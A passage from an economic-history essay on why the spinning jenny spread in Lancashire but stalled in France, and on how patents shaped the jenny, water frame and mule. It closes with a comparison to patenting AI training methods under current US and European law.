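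The contemporary estimates, as Maw and colleagues tabulate them, show the same replacement in thousands of spindles:

| Year | Estimate by | Jenny | Mule | Water frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Arkwright | 283 | 4 | 60 |
| 1787 | Colquhoun | 1,605 | 50 | 286 |
| 1789 | Colquhoun | 1,400 | 700 | 310 |
| 1811 | Crompton | 156 | 4,200 | 311 |

The figure for jennies in 1784 is lower than 357,000 because of the assumption about household jennies. The 1787 row is the estimate that Colquhoun published in 1788. In another estimate, published in 1789, mule spindles increase fourteenfold in two years while jenny spindles fall by an eighth. A shift from jennies to mules is believable, but not one this fast, so he probably undercounted the mules in the earlier estimate or overcounted them in the later one.

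Daniels recounts that Crompton collected his figures in 1811 and 1812, in a survey of the mule's effect, because he was going to ask Parliament to reward him for inventing it. He therefore had reason to make the mule look important and the other machines look obsolete. He also counted water frames together with throstles, a later and lighter development of them, and left out the English Midlands and north Wales, where water frames were common, so his combined figure for the two machines is almost certainly too low.

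The figure for jennies is more reliable. Crompton had detailed returns from Manchester, Stockport and Wigan, where jenny spinning had been most extensive, so he is unlikely to have missed many. He counted 156,000 jenny spindles, about 3 per cent of all the spindles he found. If each jenny had 120 spindles, only about 1,300 jennies were left.

Starting from Colquhoun's inflated figures makes the fall look steeper than it was. Measured from Arkwright's, the number of jenny spindles fell by about half between 1784 and 1811, while the rest of the industry grew enormously. In 1832 James Montgomery, who managed a Scottish mill, described the common jenny as "entirely out of use" for cotton, although a few were apparently still working in Stockport. Wool spinners kept theirs for much longer.

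## Why the jenny spread in Lancashire and stalled in France

French spinners could have had jennies almost as early as Lancashire spinners did. Holker's son brought one to France in 1771, the Holkers had it copied in Normandy, and the government promoted it. Yet Allen estimates that France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, nearly all of them in state-supported factories. Arkwright estimated that England already had 8,000 in 1784, most of them in family homes.

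The French had working machines and people who could build more, so secrecy doesn't explain why the jenny stalled there. Economic historians have proposed that French labour was too cheap for the jenny to be worth buying, or that French spinners could not sell enough yarn. A third explanation is that most French cotton, and the way the French prepared it, did not suit the machine. Each explanation has some merit, but the third has the best evidence.

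### Allen's calculation

Allen argues that the jenny was a good investment in England and a poor one in France. A jenny costs money at the start and saves labour afterwards, so it is worth more where labour is expensive compared with machines. He considers a woman who spins part-time at home and could replace her wheel with a jenny of 24 spindles. Her rate of return, *r*, is the interest rate at which the future savings are worth exactly what she pays for the machine:

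$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{w\,\Delta L - m}{(1+r)^t} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \Delta L = YD\left(1 - \frac{1}{P}\right)$$

Here *t* counts the years, and Δ*L* is the number of full days of work the jenny saves in a year. English money is in pence (d), twelve to the shilling, and French money is in sous, twenty to the livre. The other symbols are listed below with Allen's central values.

| Symbol | Meaning | England | France |
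|---|---|---|---|
| *J* | Price of the jenny | 840d (70 shillings) | 2,800 sous |
| *w* | A spinner's pay for a full day | 6¼d | 9 sous |
| *Y* | Days a year on which she spins | 250 | 250 |
| *D* | Share of a full day that she spins | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *P* | Output per hour compared with a wheel | 3 | 3 |
| *m* | Upkeep per year | 84d | 280 sous |
| *n* | Life of the jenny in years | 10 | 10 |

At the wheel, the spinner does the equivalent of 100 full days of work a year (250 × 0.4). The jenny does the same work in a third of the time, which saves her about 67 days a year. In England those days are worth 417d, or 333d after upkeep. Saving 333d a year for ten years gives her a return of 38 per cent on the jenny's price of 840d. In France the 67 days are worth 600 sous, or 320 after upkeep of 280. Over ten years that adds up to 3,200 sous, only slightly more than the machine's price, so the return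 is 2.5 per cent.

Allen thinks a spinner would have wanted a return of at least 15 per cent, roughly what other investments paid. He also calculates the return for nine combinations of *P* and *D*, with the jenny doubling, tripling or quadrupling output and the spinner working 30, 40 or 50 per cent of a full day. The English return ranges from 12 to 59 per cent and falls below 15 per cent in only one case. The French return only just reaches 15 per cent in the most favourable case.

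For India, Allen gets a return of minus 5.2 per cent, meaning that the savings would never have repaid the jenny's price. This figure is much more speculative. Nobody is known to have considered using a jenny in India, so Allen had to estimate what one would have cost there, and he assumed that women spinners earned half a male labourer's wage.

Even the English inputs are rough. The figure of 40 per cent comes partly from Sir Frederick Eden, who wrote in 1797 that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound a day, but one with a family only two and a half pounds a week. The figures for the jenny's upkeep and working life come from the Ambar Charkha, a four-spindle hand machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. These guesses matter less to the comparison because Allen uses the same ones for both countries. The difference between England and France in his model is the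 price of a jenny relative to a spinner's pay, which was about 134 days' pay in England and 311 in France.

### Thirty-three days a year

Allen assumes that a spinner makes no more yarn with a jenny than she did with a wheel, so if she used to spin for 100 days a year, she now spins for 33 and leaves the machine idle for the rest of the year. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, found this implausible. They pointed out that Allen himself says spinners bought jennies to increase their earnings, and that a spinner who seldom used her jenny could have hired someone to work it or rented it out.

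They therefore kept her working time at 100 days and let her output triple. They also assumed that the price of spinning a pound of cotton stayed at least as high as the cost of spinning it on a wheel, since otherwise wheel spinners would have given up. That assumption seems fair for the period when most people still used wheels, although piece rates could fall later, as Hargreaves' neighbours had feared. These changes raise the central return to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France. The French return falls below 15 per cent in only one of the nine combinations.

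Allen replied in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the jenny was still much more profitable in England than in France. He also defended his original assumption. According to Humphries and Schneider's *Losing the Thread*, he argued that spinners probably aimed for a certain level of consumption and worked less once they could reach it sooner.

Most of the English evidence is against Allen here. After the riots of 1779, writers for and against machinery agreed that women with small jennies earned more than they had at the wheel, though their estimates of the increase ranged from 20 to 400 per cent. The Lathams, a west Lancashire family whose accounts survive from before the jenny, took on extra spinning when they could get it and spent much more on clothes as a result. Allen's own estimate of the jenny's productivity relies partly on a 1780 petition from women who had been earning eight to ten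 shillings a week on 24-spindle jennies, and who seem unlikely to have stopped work after 33 days.

The dispute looks smaller when measured in pounds of cotton. Allen assumes that a wheel spinner produced about a pound per full day, or 100 lb a year. At his prices, a jenny earns its owner 15 per cent if she spins at least 60 lb a year in England or 140 lb in France. A 40 per cent increase in output, rather than a tripling, would therefore have made the jenny worthwhile for his French spinner.

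She would still have needed someone to buy the extra yarn, and Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, look to demand to explain the difference between the countries. They estimate that England imported at least three times as much raw cotton per spinner as France for most of the eighteenth century. They calculate that 51 per cent of English households in 1759, but 22 per cent of French ones in 1788, had more income than they needed for a respectable subsistence. If cotton was the first thing people bought after necessities, a much larger share of households could buy it in England than in France.

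This could explain part of the gap, but the measure is crude. Nobody counted the spinners, so Gragnolati and colleagues assume that they made up the same share of the population in both countries. The difference also does little to explain why jennies failed in one French town and succeeded in another.

### What spinners earned

Allen's argument also depends on English spinners being well paid, which Humphries and Schneider dispute in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. They collected wages and output from the records of putting-out merchants, spinning schools, farms and poor-law authorities. They found that spinning was poorly paid and that pay did not rise substantially in the years before the jenny. They trace Allen's wage series to a handful of estimates by the historian Craig Muldrew, several of which came from pamphlets by people arguing for one branch of the wool trade against another.

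Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, rejected their conclusion because he thought they had relied too much on data from part-time and low-quality workers, such as paupers in workhouses. They replied that such people were a normal part of the spinning workforce, and that more than 1,500 further observations had confirmed their results.

Humphries and Schneider also point out that masters paid by weight, so it made no difference to them whether a spinner took one day or two to spin a pound. A slow spinner could earn very little and still produce expensive yarn. The piece rate would have encouraged masters to look for a machine, but in Humphries and Schneider's data it does not follow the path needed to explain that search either.

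The evidence for cotton is thin because hand spinning left few records. The few that survive from Lancashire suggest that piece rates for cotton spinning rose by as much as half in the century before 1770. Cotton spinners were also particularly scarce around Blackburn. Oswaldtwistle lay on the edge of the cotton district, where Yorkshire merchants were paying women to spin worsted, a yarn made from long-fibred wool. A 1767 list of Catholics in two neighbouring townships includes nine women who spun worsted and three who spun cotton. Three of the worsted spinners had husbands who wove cotton checks.

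Weavers of checks and stripes could save money by using more linen, which was much cheaper than cotton yarn. Weavers of Blackburn greys, probably including Hargreaves, could not do this because the cloth needed equal amounts of cotton and linen to print well. Since they had to get their own weft spun, a jenny at home would have been worth having even if English wages had generally been low.

### What a small jenny cost

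The price of the jenny is probably the most doubtful of Allen's inputs. He could find prices only for workshop machines with 60 to 80 spindles, which cost about 140 shillings in England and 280 livres in France in the late 1780s. He guessed that a 24-spindle jenny cost half as much.

The jenny seems to have cost much less than that. In 1774 and 1777 the overseers of the poor at Worsley and Swinton, near Manchester, bought two jennies for paupers to use at home, for 34 and 36 shillings. Their size is uncertain, but at that price they probably had no more than 24 spindles. Holker reported in 1773 that a jenny with 25 to 30 spindles cost no more than twenty ordinary spinning wheels. The Lathams had paid two shillings each for cotton wheels, so a jenny of that size would have cost about 40 shillings, no more per spindle than a wheel.

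Allen values a wheel at about one shilling, based on probate inventories, and a jenny at 70 shillings, and concludes that Hargreaves raised the capital each spinner used seventyfold. With a wheel at two shillings and a jenny at 36, the increase is eighteenfold, which makes the jenny look like a much less drastic change.

It also changes the returns. If the English jenny costs 36 shillings, or 432d, and everything else in Allen's formula stays the same, including his assumption of constant output, upkeep at a tenth of the price falls to 43d a year and the yearly saving rises to 373d. The return is then 86 per cent. These jennies may have spun less if they had fewer than 24 spindles, but Maw and colleagues estimate that even a sixteen-spindle jenny did the work of about three wheels, the value of *P* used here.

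There is no comparable price for a small French jenny. If Allen's French figure is too high by the same proportion, the machine cost 1,440 sous and returned 29 per cent.

| Assumptions | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Same output, Allen's prices | 38% | 2.5% |
| Same working time, Allen's prices | 139% | 54% |
| Same output, jenny at 36 shillings and its French equivalent | 86% | 29% |

The lower price makes it easier to explain why Lancashire families bought jennies. At 36 shillings, a jenny would have earned a return of 15 per cent even for a woman whose labour was worth only 2d a day, so the finding that spinners were poorly paid does not seriously weaken the explanation. But the lower price also makes the French failure harder to explain. On these figures a French spinner should have wanted a jenny too, so something missing from the formula must have deterred her.

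### Cotton that suited the machine

A woman spinning at a wheel could feel the cotton between her fingers, ease off at a thin place and tease out a lump. The jenny's clasp stretched every roving by the same amount, so if one had a weak spot, the thread broke. Jennies therefore needed long, strong fibres and even rovings.

Lancashire already had both. In the mid-1760s about 82 per cent of the cotton its spinners used came from the Americas, mostly from the West Indies. American cotton had longer fibres than cotton from the eastern Mediterranean, then called Levant cotton, and cost more. Lancashire workers washed it with soap, carded it slowly on expensive cards with evenly spaced teeth, and made it into rovings. They had prepared cotton this way for the spinning wheel long before the jenny was invented.

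Normandy, the main cotton district in France, also used American cotton from the late 1730s, but wars interrupted the supply. Levant cotton, which a Rouen merchant described in 1773 as short and hard, remained common. Norman workers did not wash their cotton. Their cards had irregular teeth that tore the fibres, and they spun the carded cotton into yarn without making rovings first.

By 1773, manufacturers at Rouen had known about English cards for twenty years, but few used them because a worker could card only half as much cotton with them. This was reasonable for makers of coarse cloth, since more careful carding would have cost them more than it was worth.

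Lancashire and Rouen also measured yarn differently. Lancashire spinners wound theirs into hanks on a standard reel, so a merchant could tell how fine it was by counting the hanks in a pound, and he paid more for finer yarn. In the early 1750s a spinner got 11d for spinning a pound of cotton into twelve hanks and 27d for spinning it into twenty-four. Reels in Rouen came in different sizes. Norman women mostly bought their own cotton and sold the yarn, and without a standard measure they had less reason to spin carefully.

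Allen's formula leaves out the cost of preparing cotton for spinning. The omission doesn't matter for Lancashire, where a family that bought a jenny could go on carding and roving as before. But a Norman family that bought one also had to start preparing its cotton in a more expensive way.

A rough calculation can start from the assumption most favourable to the French jenny, that its owner kept working 100 days and spun 300 lb a year. At Allen's prices, her return falls from 54 per cent to 15 if better preparation costs an extra 3.2 sous a pound. Holker wrote in 1755 that Lancashire had one woman carding and roving for every three at the final spinning. If each of the three spun a pound a day, preparation took a third of a day per pound, which would have cost 3 sous at a French spinner's wage. Not all of this would have been extra, because the Normans were already paying for rougher carding,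 but they would also have had to buy better cotton and better cards. Together these costs could easily have removed most of the gain from the jenny.

The problem was worst for coarse yarn. It takes less time to spin, so the jenny saved less labour, but the preparation still had to be good enough to keep the threads from breaking. A French report of 1793 found that jennies had been profitable only for yarn of about fifteen to twenty-four hanks to the pound. According to Holker, sixteen hanks was the finest yarn anyone could spin from Levant cotton on a wheel, and most yarn made from it must have been much coarser. Very little yarn was therefore both coarse enough to spin from Levant cotton and fine enough for the jenny to be profitable.

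Indian women spun some of the finest cotton yarn in the world from short-fibred cotton, but they did it slowly by hand, and low wages made this affordable. Allen's argument about the price of labour probably does apply here.

### Velvet at Rouen, coarse cloth at Noyon

The French record fits this explanation well. Holker and his son used jennies successfully in their own works at Rouen and Sens, where they made cotton velvet from fine yarn. Influential people then pressed them to supply jennies to other towns, including Villefranche, north of Lyon, where manufacturers made cheap cloth for printing from Levant cotton. The younger Holker complied reluctantly, and warned in 1777 that the machine was useful only for spinning fine cotton.

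Louis-Casimir Brown, the government's inspector of manufactures in Picardy, came to the same view. In 1779 he reported on a jenny that spun yarn for velvet at Amiens and recommended long, soft cotton from Brazil and Cayenne. He wrote that Levant cotton was too short, dry and brittle, and that yarn made from it would not repay the cost of the work.

The 1781 estimate of more than 1,200 jennies in France is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Most were probably machines of thirty spindles or more in workshops that made velvet and other special cloths. The estimate is also higher than Allen's figure of 900 for 1790. Some owners may have abandoned their jennies between those dates, but the counts are too rough for the difference to mean much.

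The clearest failure was at Noyon in Picardy, where spinners were given forty jennies in the 1780s to make yarn for a coarse cloth of cotton and linen. By 1789 only six were still in use. An official reported that the machines' shortcomings had become clear and that people had gone back to the great wheel, a large spinning wheel used standing up. Because the spinners had tried the jennies themselves, their decision is better evidence than any calculation of what a jenny should have earned.

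### Barcelona

The jenny did better in Catalonia, and Allen's model fits the evidence there too. Martínez-Galarraga and Prat, in *Wages and prices in early Catalan industrialisation*, found that a spinner in the late 1780s earned at least 6 Catalan sous a day and that a 36-spindle jenny cost about 900. Relative to the price of a jenny, her pay was about 90 per cent of an English spinner's and more than twice a French spinner's. With these figures, Allen's formula gives a return of about 32 per cent.

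Catalonia was not a high-wage region, and its building labourers were far poorer than London's. But exports of printed cotton boomed after 1783, and a tariff had raised the price of the imported yarn that Barcelona's printers used. Spinners suddenly became scarce. This is good evidence that the price of labour mattered, though it was the price of spinners' labour during a boom, much as it had been around Blackburn.

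Getting the machine to work took time. Two French machine-makers, Pontet and Pradel, brought the jenny to Barcelona in 1784. Their backer, de Gaubert, later told the authorities that it had taken a year to perfect. He was asking for public money, so he had reason to stress the difficulty, but his accounts do record about eleven months' wages for Pradel. They also include a payment for a "secret", which seems to have been a way of treating the cotton before spinning. Having the machine and two people who knew how to build it was apparently not enough without this treatment.

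The Royal Company, a chartered company of Barcelona's cotton printers, then set up a mill with fourteen jennies. In 1786 its workshop needed five people to prepare cotton for every four at the jennies. In 1791 the average spinner produced a disappointing 0.9 lb of yarn a day, about what Allen expects from an Englishwoman at a spinning wheel, although the mill's yarn may have been finer. Most of the spinners were girls whose families also needed them at home, and they would not keep regular hours. The company closed the mill in about 1792.

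The same machine then spread quickly through homes and small family workshops. Catalonia had at least 108 jennies by 1791, and by the start of the nineteenth century they had about 90,000 spindles. In 1797 the company began leasing jennies to families, and cut what it paid them from 12 sous a pound to 7.5. Martínez-Galarraga and Prat calculate that this was highly profitable for the company. Fathers could get their daughters to work long hours at home, which the mill's foremen had failed to do.

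### Paying for what the jenny needed

The jenny was easier to copy than to use well in all three countries. Carpenters in Normandy and Barcelona built jennies within a few years of seeing one. Using them well required suitable cotton, good rovings, people willing to work them and buyers for the yarn, just as running a downloaded AI model requires suitable chips. A government could give forty jennies to the spinners of Noyon much more easily than it could change the cotton they bought or how they carded it.

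Lancashire had most of these things before the jenny existed, which is a large part of why the machine looked so easy to adopt there. Even so, its spinners soon ran short of rovings. Preparation had accounted for about a third of the cost of making yarn by hand, and for 43 per cent in a French workshop with thirty-spindle jennies. Lancashire manufacturers responded in the 1770s with machines for cleaning, carding and roving. The overseers at Worsley and Swinton bought a carding machine in 1780 to supply their jennies. It cost more than £16, about nine times as much as a jenny.

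## What patents did for Hargreaves, Arkwright and Crompton, and what they can do for AI

Hargreaves' patent of July 1770 meant that, in theory, anyone in England who built or used a jenny needed his permission, but there is no record of anyone paying for it. Arkwright, whose first patent was a year older, sold licences in eight counties and became very rich. Crompton never applied for a patent on the mule. The three machines did similar work in the same trade and were all invented within about fifteen years, so comparing them gives some idea of how a patent affects the spread of an invention, although they differed in more than their legal position.

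An English patent then lasted fourteen years. Under the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, the Crown could grant a patent to the "true and first inventor" of a new manufacture, provided no one else was already using it. By Hargreaves' time the inventor also had to file a specification, a description detailed enough for others to make the machine once the patent ran out.

### Hargreaves and the manufacturers

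Hargreaves' patent, no. 962, is dated 12 July 1770. Five days later, as Daniels found, a notice in the *Manchester Mercury* announced it and offered ten guineas for information about anyone who made, used or sold the machine. Ten guineas would have bought nearly six small jennies. On 25 September another notice replied that people in and around Manchester were already using several kinds of spinning engine, and invited manufacturers to a meeting at the Bull's Head Inn on 2 October.

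According to Baines, Hargreaves gave notice of legal actions against several Lancashire manufacturers, who sent a delegate to Nottingham to offer £3,000 for permission to use the jenny. Hargreaves first asked for £7,000 and then refused to go below £4,000, so the talks failed and the actions went ahead. His attorney, a Mr Evans, then learned that Hargreaves had sold jennies before leaving Lancashire, and dropped the actions because he no longer expected to win.

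Daniels doubts that anyone offered £3,000. The notice calling the Manchester meeting was defiant, and the manufacturers were generally hostile to patentees. The sums they raised for other inventors support him. In 1771 they gave Thomas Highs 200 guineas for a "double jenny" he demonstrated in the Manchester Exchange, and in 1782 their trade committee set out to raise £200 for a man named Milne, who had a machine for making rovings. An offer of £3,000 would have been far larger than either sum, and for a machine they were already using. But the story seems to come from the son of Hargreaves' partner, whose family would have shared the money. Perhaps there was a negotiation and the family remembered the figures as larger than they were.

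If the offer was real, Hargreaves lost a large sum by holding out for another £1,000. A patent that would fail in court can still be worth money while the other side is unsure whether it would fail. Hargreaves' patent lost its value once the earlier sales came to light.

Baines found Arkwright's later claim that Hargreaves died "in obscurity and great distress" to be untrue. Arkwright was asking Parliament for help when he made it, and the story of a ruined inventor helped his case. The Nottingham mill did moderately well, and after Hargreaves died in 1778 his widow received £400 for his share of it. A later estimate, which Daniels repeats, put his property at £4,000. Hargreaves earned his living by spinning with the jenny, which he might have done without a patent.

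### The same rule today

Hargreaves' patent would also have failed under modern law, because an invention must be new when the inventor applies, and the inventor's own sales and publications can destroy its novelty.

The European Patent Convention is the stricter system. Anything made public anywhere in the world before the filing date counts against the application, even if the inventor disclosed it. The only exceptions are for disclosures in the six months before filing, either by someone who clearly abused the inventor's trust or through display at certain official exhibitions. In July 2025 the European Patent Office's highest board confirmed, in decision G 1/23, that a product on the market counts even if no expert could have analysed and reproduced it. A jenny sold before filing would have counted even without that ruling, because a joiner could copy one after a single look.

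US law gives inventors a year to file for a patent after their own first disclosure or sale. Hargreaves had sold his jennies by 1768 and got his patent in 1770, so he would probably have missed that deadline as well. Swearing the buyers to secrecy would not have helped him, since the US Supreme Court held in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019) that a confidential sale still counts.

The American rule also applies to secret methods. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), a US appeals court held that a company could not patent a secret process after selling products made with it for more than a year. On this reasoning, Hargreaves' year to apply might have begun when he first sold cloth with jenny-spun weft. In Europe, selling the cloth would not have prevented a patent, because nobody could tell from it how he had spun the yarn.

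AI developers face the same problem. A company that trains a model by a secret method and sells access to it for two years may no longer be able to patent the method in the United States, though how far the *Celanese* rule applies to a model's answers is debatable. A company also loses its European rights at once if its researchers post a paper describing an invention before it files an application. Google avoided this with the transformer, the design behind most large language models, by filing its first application in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers posted their paper on it.

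### Arkwright's two patents

Arkwright's 1769 patent covered spinning by rollers, and his patent of December 1775 covered machines for preparing cotton for spinning by carding, drawing (which evens out the carded strands) and roving. He advertised licences, charged for them by the spindle, and sometimes took a share in the licensee's mill. By his own figures, the buyers of his machines and licences had invested at least £60,000 by 1782, and he and his partners had invested more than £30,000.

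Secondary accounts of Arkwright's lawsuits conflict. The bookseller Elton Engineering Books, in its description of *The trial of a cause, instituted by Richard Pepper Arden*, writes that Arkwright successfully sued nine firms in 1781 and that there were about 30,000 infringements by 1785. According to Baines, who used the trial records, Arkwright began nine actions in 1781, only one came to trial, and he lost it. The number 30,000 comes from the opposing lawyer in 1785, who said that 30,000 people worked in mills set up in defiance of the patent.

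The 1781 case was decided on the specification of the 1775 patent. The first item in the specification was a hammer for beating hemp, which had no use in cotton spinning. The specification left out the wheels that drove the whole machine, and its drawings had no scale. The man who drew up the formal part testified that Arkwright had told him to make it as obscure as he could. Mechanics said they could not build the machines from the specification, and the jury found against Arkwright.

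Arkwright tried again in February 1785 and won. James Watt was among the witnesses who said the specification was good enough. Watt did not like Arkwright, but he had a steam-engine patent of his own to worry about. After the 1781 verdict, Watt had written to his partner, "I begin to have little faith in patents".

Manchester manufacturers had built many mills in reliance on the 1781 verdict, and they immediately obtained a writ to test the patent's validity. At the trial in June 1785 they attacked it on several grounds. Highs and Kay testified that Arkwright had got the rollers from Highs, through Kay. Hargreaves' widow and son claimed that Hargreaves had invented the crank and comb, a toothed plate that strips carded cotton off its cylinder in a continuous film. The son of Hargreaves' partner later told Baines that the device had instead come from Arkwright, one of whose workmen had chalked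 the pattern on a table for them. The jury took less than a minute to find against Arkwright, and in November the court refused him a new trial.

Writers often treat 1785 as the year the water frame became free. The dates are less tidy than that:

| Period | Spinning by rollers | Carding, drawing and roving machines |
|---|---|---|
| July 1769 to December 1775 | Protected | No patent |
| December 1775 to 1781 | Protected | Protected |
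| 1781 to July 1783 | Protected | Open in practice after the verdict |
| July 1783 to February 1785 | Patent expired | Open in practice |
| February to June 1785 | Expired, but the 1775 patent covered rollers used for roving | Protected again |
| After June 1785 | Free | Free |

### Did the patent slow the water frame?

There were many more mills after 1785. Colquhoun's list for 1787 has 143 in Britain, 119 of them in England. Derwent Valley Mills' *History & Development*, citing the historian Stanley Chapman, gives 208 mills of Arkwright's type by 1788. Most of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting, since 65 new mills in a year would be a lot.

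There is no equally good count of mills from before 1785, but the number of spindles gives a rough one. Maw and colleagues report Arkwright's estimate of 60,000 water-frame spindles in England in 1784, and Colquhoun's of 286,000 in Britain in 1787. Colquhoun's figures work out at 2,000 spindles a mill. At that size, England would have had about thirty mills in 1784, or sixty if mills averaged only 1,000 spindles.

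The number of English mills rose from one at Cromford in 1771 to between thirty and sixty in 1784, doubling every two to three years, and then reached 119 in 1787. These counts are too imprecise to show whether growth sped up after 1784. If there were thirty mills that year, the doubling time fell to eighteen months, a clear acceleration, but if there were sixty, it was about three years, no faster than before.

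The spindle counts are clearer evidence of an acceleration. Water-frame spindles in England roughly quadrupled between 1784 and 1787, after allowing for the Scottish and Welsh mills. There was only enough cotton for jenny spindles to have about doubled, although Colquhoun's own figures imply that they grew more than fivefold. If the lower estimate is right, the water frame gained on the jenny once the law stopped protecting Arkwright.

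Much of the growth came before the final verdict, however. In 1782 Arkwright said the whole business employed a little over 5,000 people. If the opposing lawyer's figure for 1785 is even half right, the unlicensed mills alone employed several times as many by then. Both men had reason to exaggerate, but manufacturers seem to have started building in earnest after the 1781 verdict. Baines gave the last trial too much credit when he took the rapid growth after 1785 as proof that the annulment was "a great national advantage". Some of that growth would have come anyway, because cotton imports doubled between 1784 and 1787.

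While Arkwright's patents were in force, the water frame spread more slowly than the jenny, whose numbers doubled every seventeen to twenty-two months. But the two machines differed in more important ways than patent protection. Arkwright's Manchester mill cost about £4,000, the price of more than 2,000 small jennies. A mill also needed a river or another source of power, and workers who would come to it every day. Lancashire manufacturers at first refused to buy Arkwright's yarn. He and his partners turned to making all-cotton calico, but then found that it was charged double duty and that printed calico was illegal to wear, until Parliament changed the law in 1774. Arkwright said he and his partners had spent five years and £12,000 before they made any profit.

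Arkwright was partly responsible for one of these differences. According to the Landmark Trust, he licensed the frame only in units of a thousand spindles, which confined it to factories. The machine in his 1769 specification has four spindles and is driven by a horse. Small frames might never have been profitable, since horses were too expensive even for a Nottingham mill full of them. But under his terms nobody could lawfully try one in a workshop, as people were doing with the jenny. The patent may have affected who owned water frames more than how many there were.

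### Crompton's reward

Crompton's mule is better evidence that a patent, in this case Arkwright's, held a machine back. The mule drew out the cotton with rollers, so until July 1783 nobody could lawfully use one without Arkwright's permission. John Kennedy, a Manchester spinner who knew Crompton well, thought fewer than a thousand mule spindles were at work before 1783. Arkwright estimated that there were about 4,000 in 1784, and Colquhoun estimated 50,000 in 1787. The patent was not the only obstacle, because the early mules were crude, with wooden rollers, and other makers were improving them in the same years.

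It may also help explain why Crompton did not apply for a patent. Daniels points to the rollers and to the advice Crompton got, rather than to the usual explanation that he was too poor or too unworldly. Crompton showed the mule in confidence to John Pilkington, a Bolton merchant who soon joined the trade committee fighting Arkwright. Pilkington apparently told him to make the mule public and rely on a subscription.

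By the end of 1780, so many people were trying to find out how Crompton spun such fine yarn that he felt he had to publish the machine or destroy it. Eighty-four people and firms promised him money, most of them a guinea or half a guinea. The promises add up to about £72, and some subscribers never paid. Accounts of what he received range from £50 to £106. He said the money was just enough to build another mule with four more spindles.

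A second subscription for Crompton in 1802 and 1803 raised a few hundred pounds before war with France interrupted it. In 1812, after his survey had found more than four million mule spindles, Parliament granted him £5,000, little more than a farthing a spindle. In 1781, twenty-two firms had each paid a shilling a spindle, over forty times as much, towards the cost of fighting Arkwright in court. Crompton put his sons into a bleaching business, which soon failed, and in his last years he lived on an annuity of £63 that friends had bought him.

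### Did weak patents help improvement?

Allen thinks the jenny improved quickly in the 1770s through collective invention, as the Cleveland blast furnaces did later. Nobody patented the vertical wheel or the wider frames, and each builder could copy what the others had done. He has little evidence for this in the jenny's case, because few of the builders left any record.

Kennedy described the same thing happening to the mule. High wages drew men from other trades into mule spinning, and they repaired the machines with what they knew from those trades. A smith would suggest a piece of iron and a shoemaker a strip of leather, and the others kept whatever worked. Henry Stones of Horwich replaced the wooden rollers with metal ones, which allowed a mule to have 100 spindles or more, and by the 1790s some had 400. The holder of a strong patent on the mule could have charged a fee for each of these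 experiments or forbidden them.

Maw and colleagues conclude that these small improvements, which made the machines larger and faster, raised spinners' productivity more than the original change from hand to machine spinning did.

But a system that let everyone improve a finished machine for free could also have discouraged inventors from developing new ones. Hargreaves spent years on the jenny and Crompton more than four on the mule, and neither could have been sure of getting anything back. Allen himself argues that people undertook such costly development work only where they expected it to pay. Crompton's later work provides a small piece of evidence for this discouragement. A few years after making the mule public, he worked on a new carding machine, but according to his biographer, he destroyed it because he expected people to steal it.

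Lancashire manufacturers paid some inventors through subscriptions and prizes, and later improvers of the mule took out patents. William Kelly patented a self-acting mule in 1792, and Richard Roberts patented a much better one in 1825. So the record doesn't show that an industry can do without rewards. The case for weak patents is strongest for improvements that are cheap to try and easy to see, made by people who earn their living by using the machine. Changing a strap on a mule fits this description, and so does fine-tuning a downloaded model, but training a leading model from scratch costs far too much.

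### What an AI developer can patent

A model's weights are a poor candidate for a patent because they are a list of numbers. Developers instead patent methods, such as ways of training a model, arranging its layers, or running it on less hardware.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has become more willing to allow such claims. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), its appeals panel considered a method of training one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. The panel held that the method improved how the model itself works, and so was more than an abstract mathematical idea. The office made the decision binding on its judges in November, and in December it instructed its examiners to apply it. But in *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025), a US appeals court threw out patents that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data, in that case the scheduling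 of television programmes and live events.

The European Patent Office asks whether an invention has a technical purpose. The 2025 edition of its *Guidelines for Examination* treats machine-learning algorithms as abstract mathematics unless someone applies them to a technical problem or adapts them to particular hardware. Detecting irregular heartbeats qualifies, but sorting documents solely by the content of their text does not. This is a problem for developers of language models because much of their work is with text.

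Both systems also require a human inventor. The US patent office's November 2025 guidance treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention. If a model devised a new training method that no person had conceived, nobody could patent it in the US.

### Publication, borders and private data centres

A patent applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out. Patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after filing, usually before deciding whether to grant the patent. This arrangement may not suit a developer of closed models. If open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, rivals may have something equivalent before the application is published.

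Under the European guidelines, a developer applying for a patent must describe the features of the training data that the invention depends on, but generally does not have to provide the data itself. The developer does not have to publish the model's weights either. A rival can therefore learn a useful technique from the patent and still have most of the expensive work left to do. But a developer who discloses too little to explain the invention can lose the patent, as Arkwright did.

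A patent also applies only in the country that granted it. Manchester manufacturers complained in 1785 that Arkwright's machines were running without restriction in Scotland and Ireland, and feared that the industry would move there. A US patent likewise cannot stop a company from training a model in China. US law lets a patent owner block imports of goods made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) an appeals court ruled that this covers only physical goods, not information. Weights and text sent over the internet would probably count as information.

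Even in the country that granted the patent, the owner has to find out about infringement. Hargreaves offered informers ten guineas because jennies were in other people's cottages. AI developers train their models in private data centres, and a finished model's answers seldom reveal which method produced it. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can inspect how its layers are arranged, but usually not how the developer trained it. Patent owners do sometimes find grounds to sue. The computer scientist Joseph Bates showed Google his chip designs and later accused it of using them in its AI processors. His company, Singular Computing, sued in 2019. Google denied infringing, and the two sides settled in January 2024.

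### How developers use their patents

AI companies file many patents but rarely use them to try to stop one another. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions with patent filings between 2014 and 2023, more than 38,000 of them from China. Google obtained its US patent on the transformer in 2019 but let its competitors build their models on the same design.

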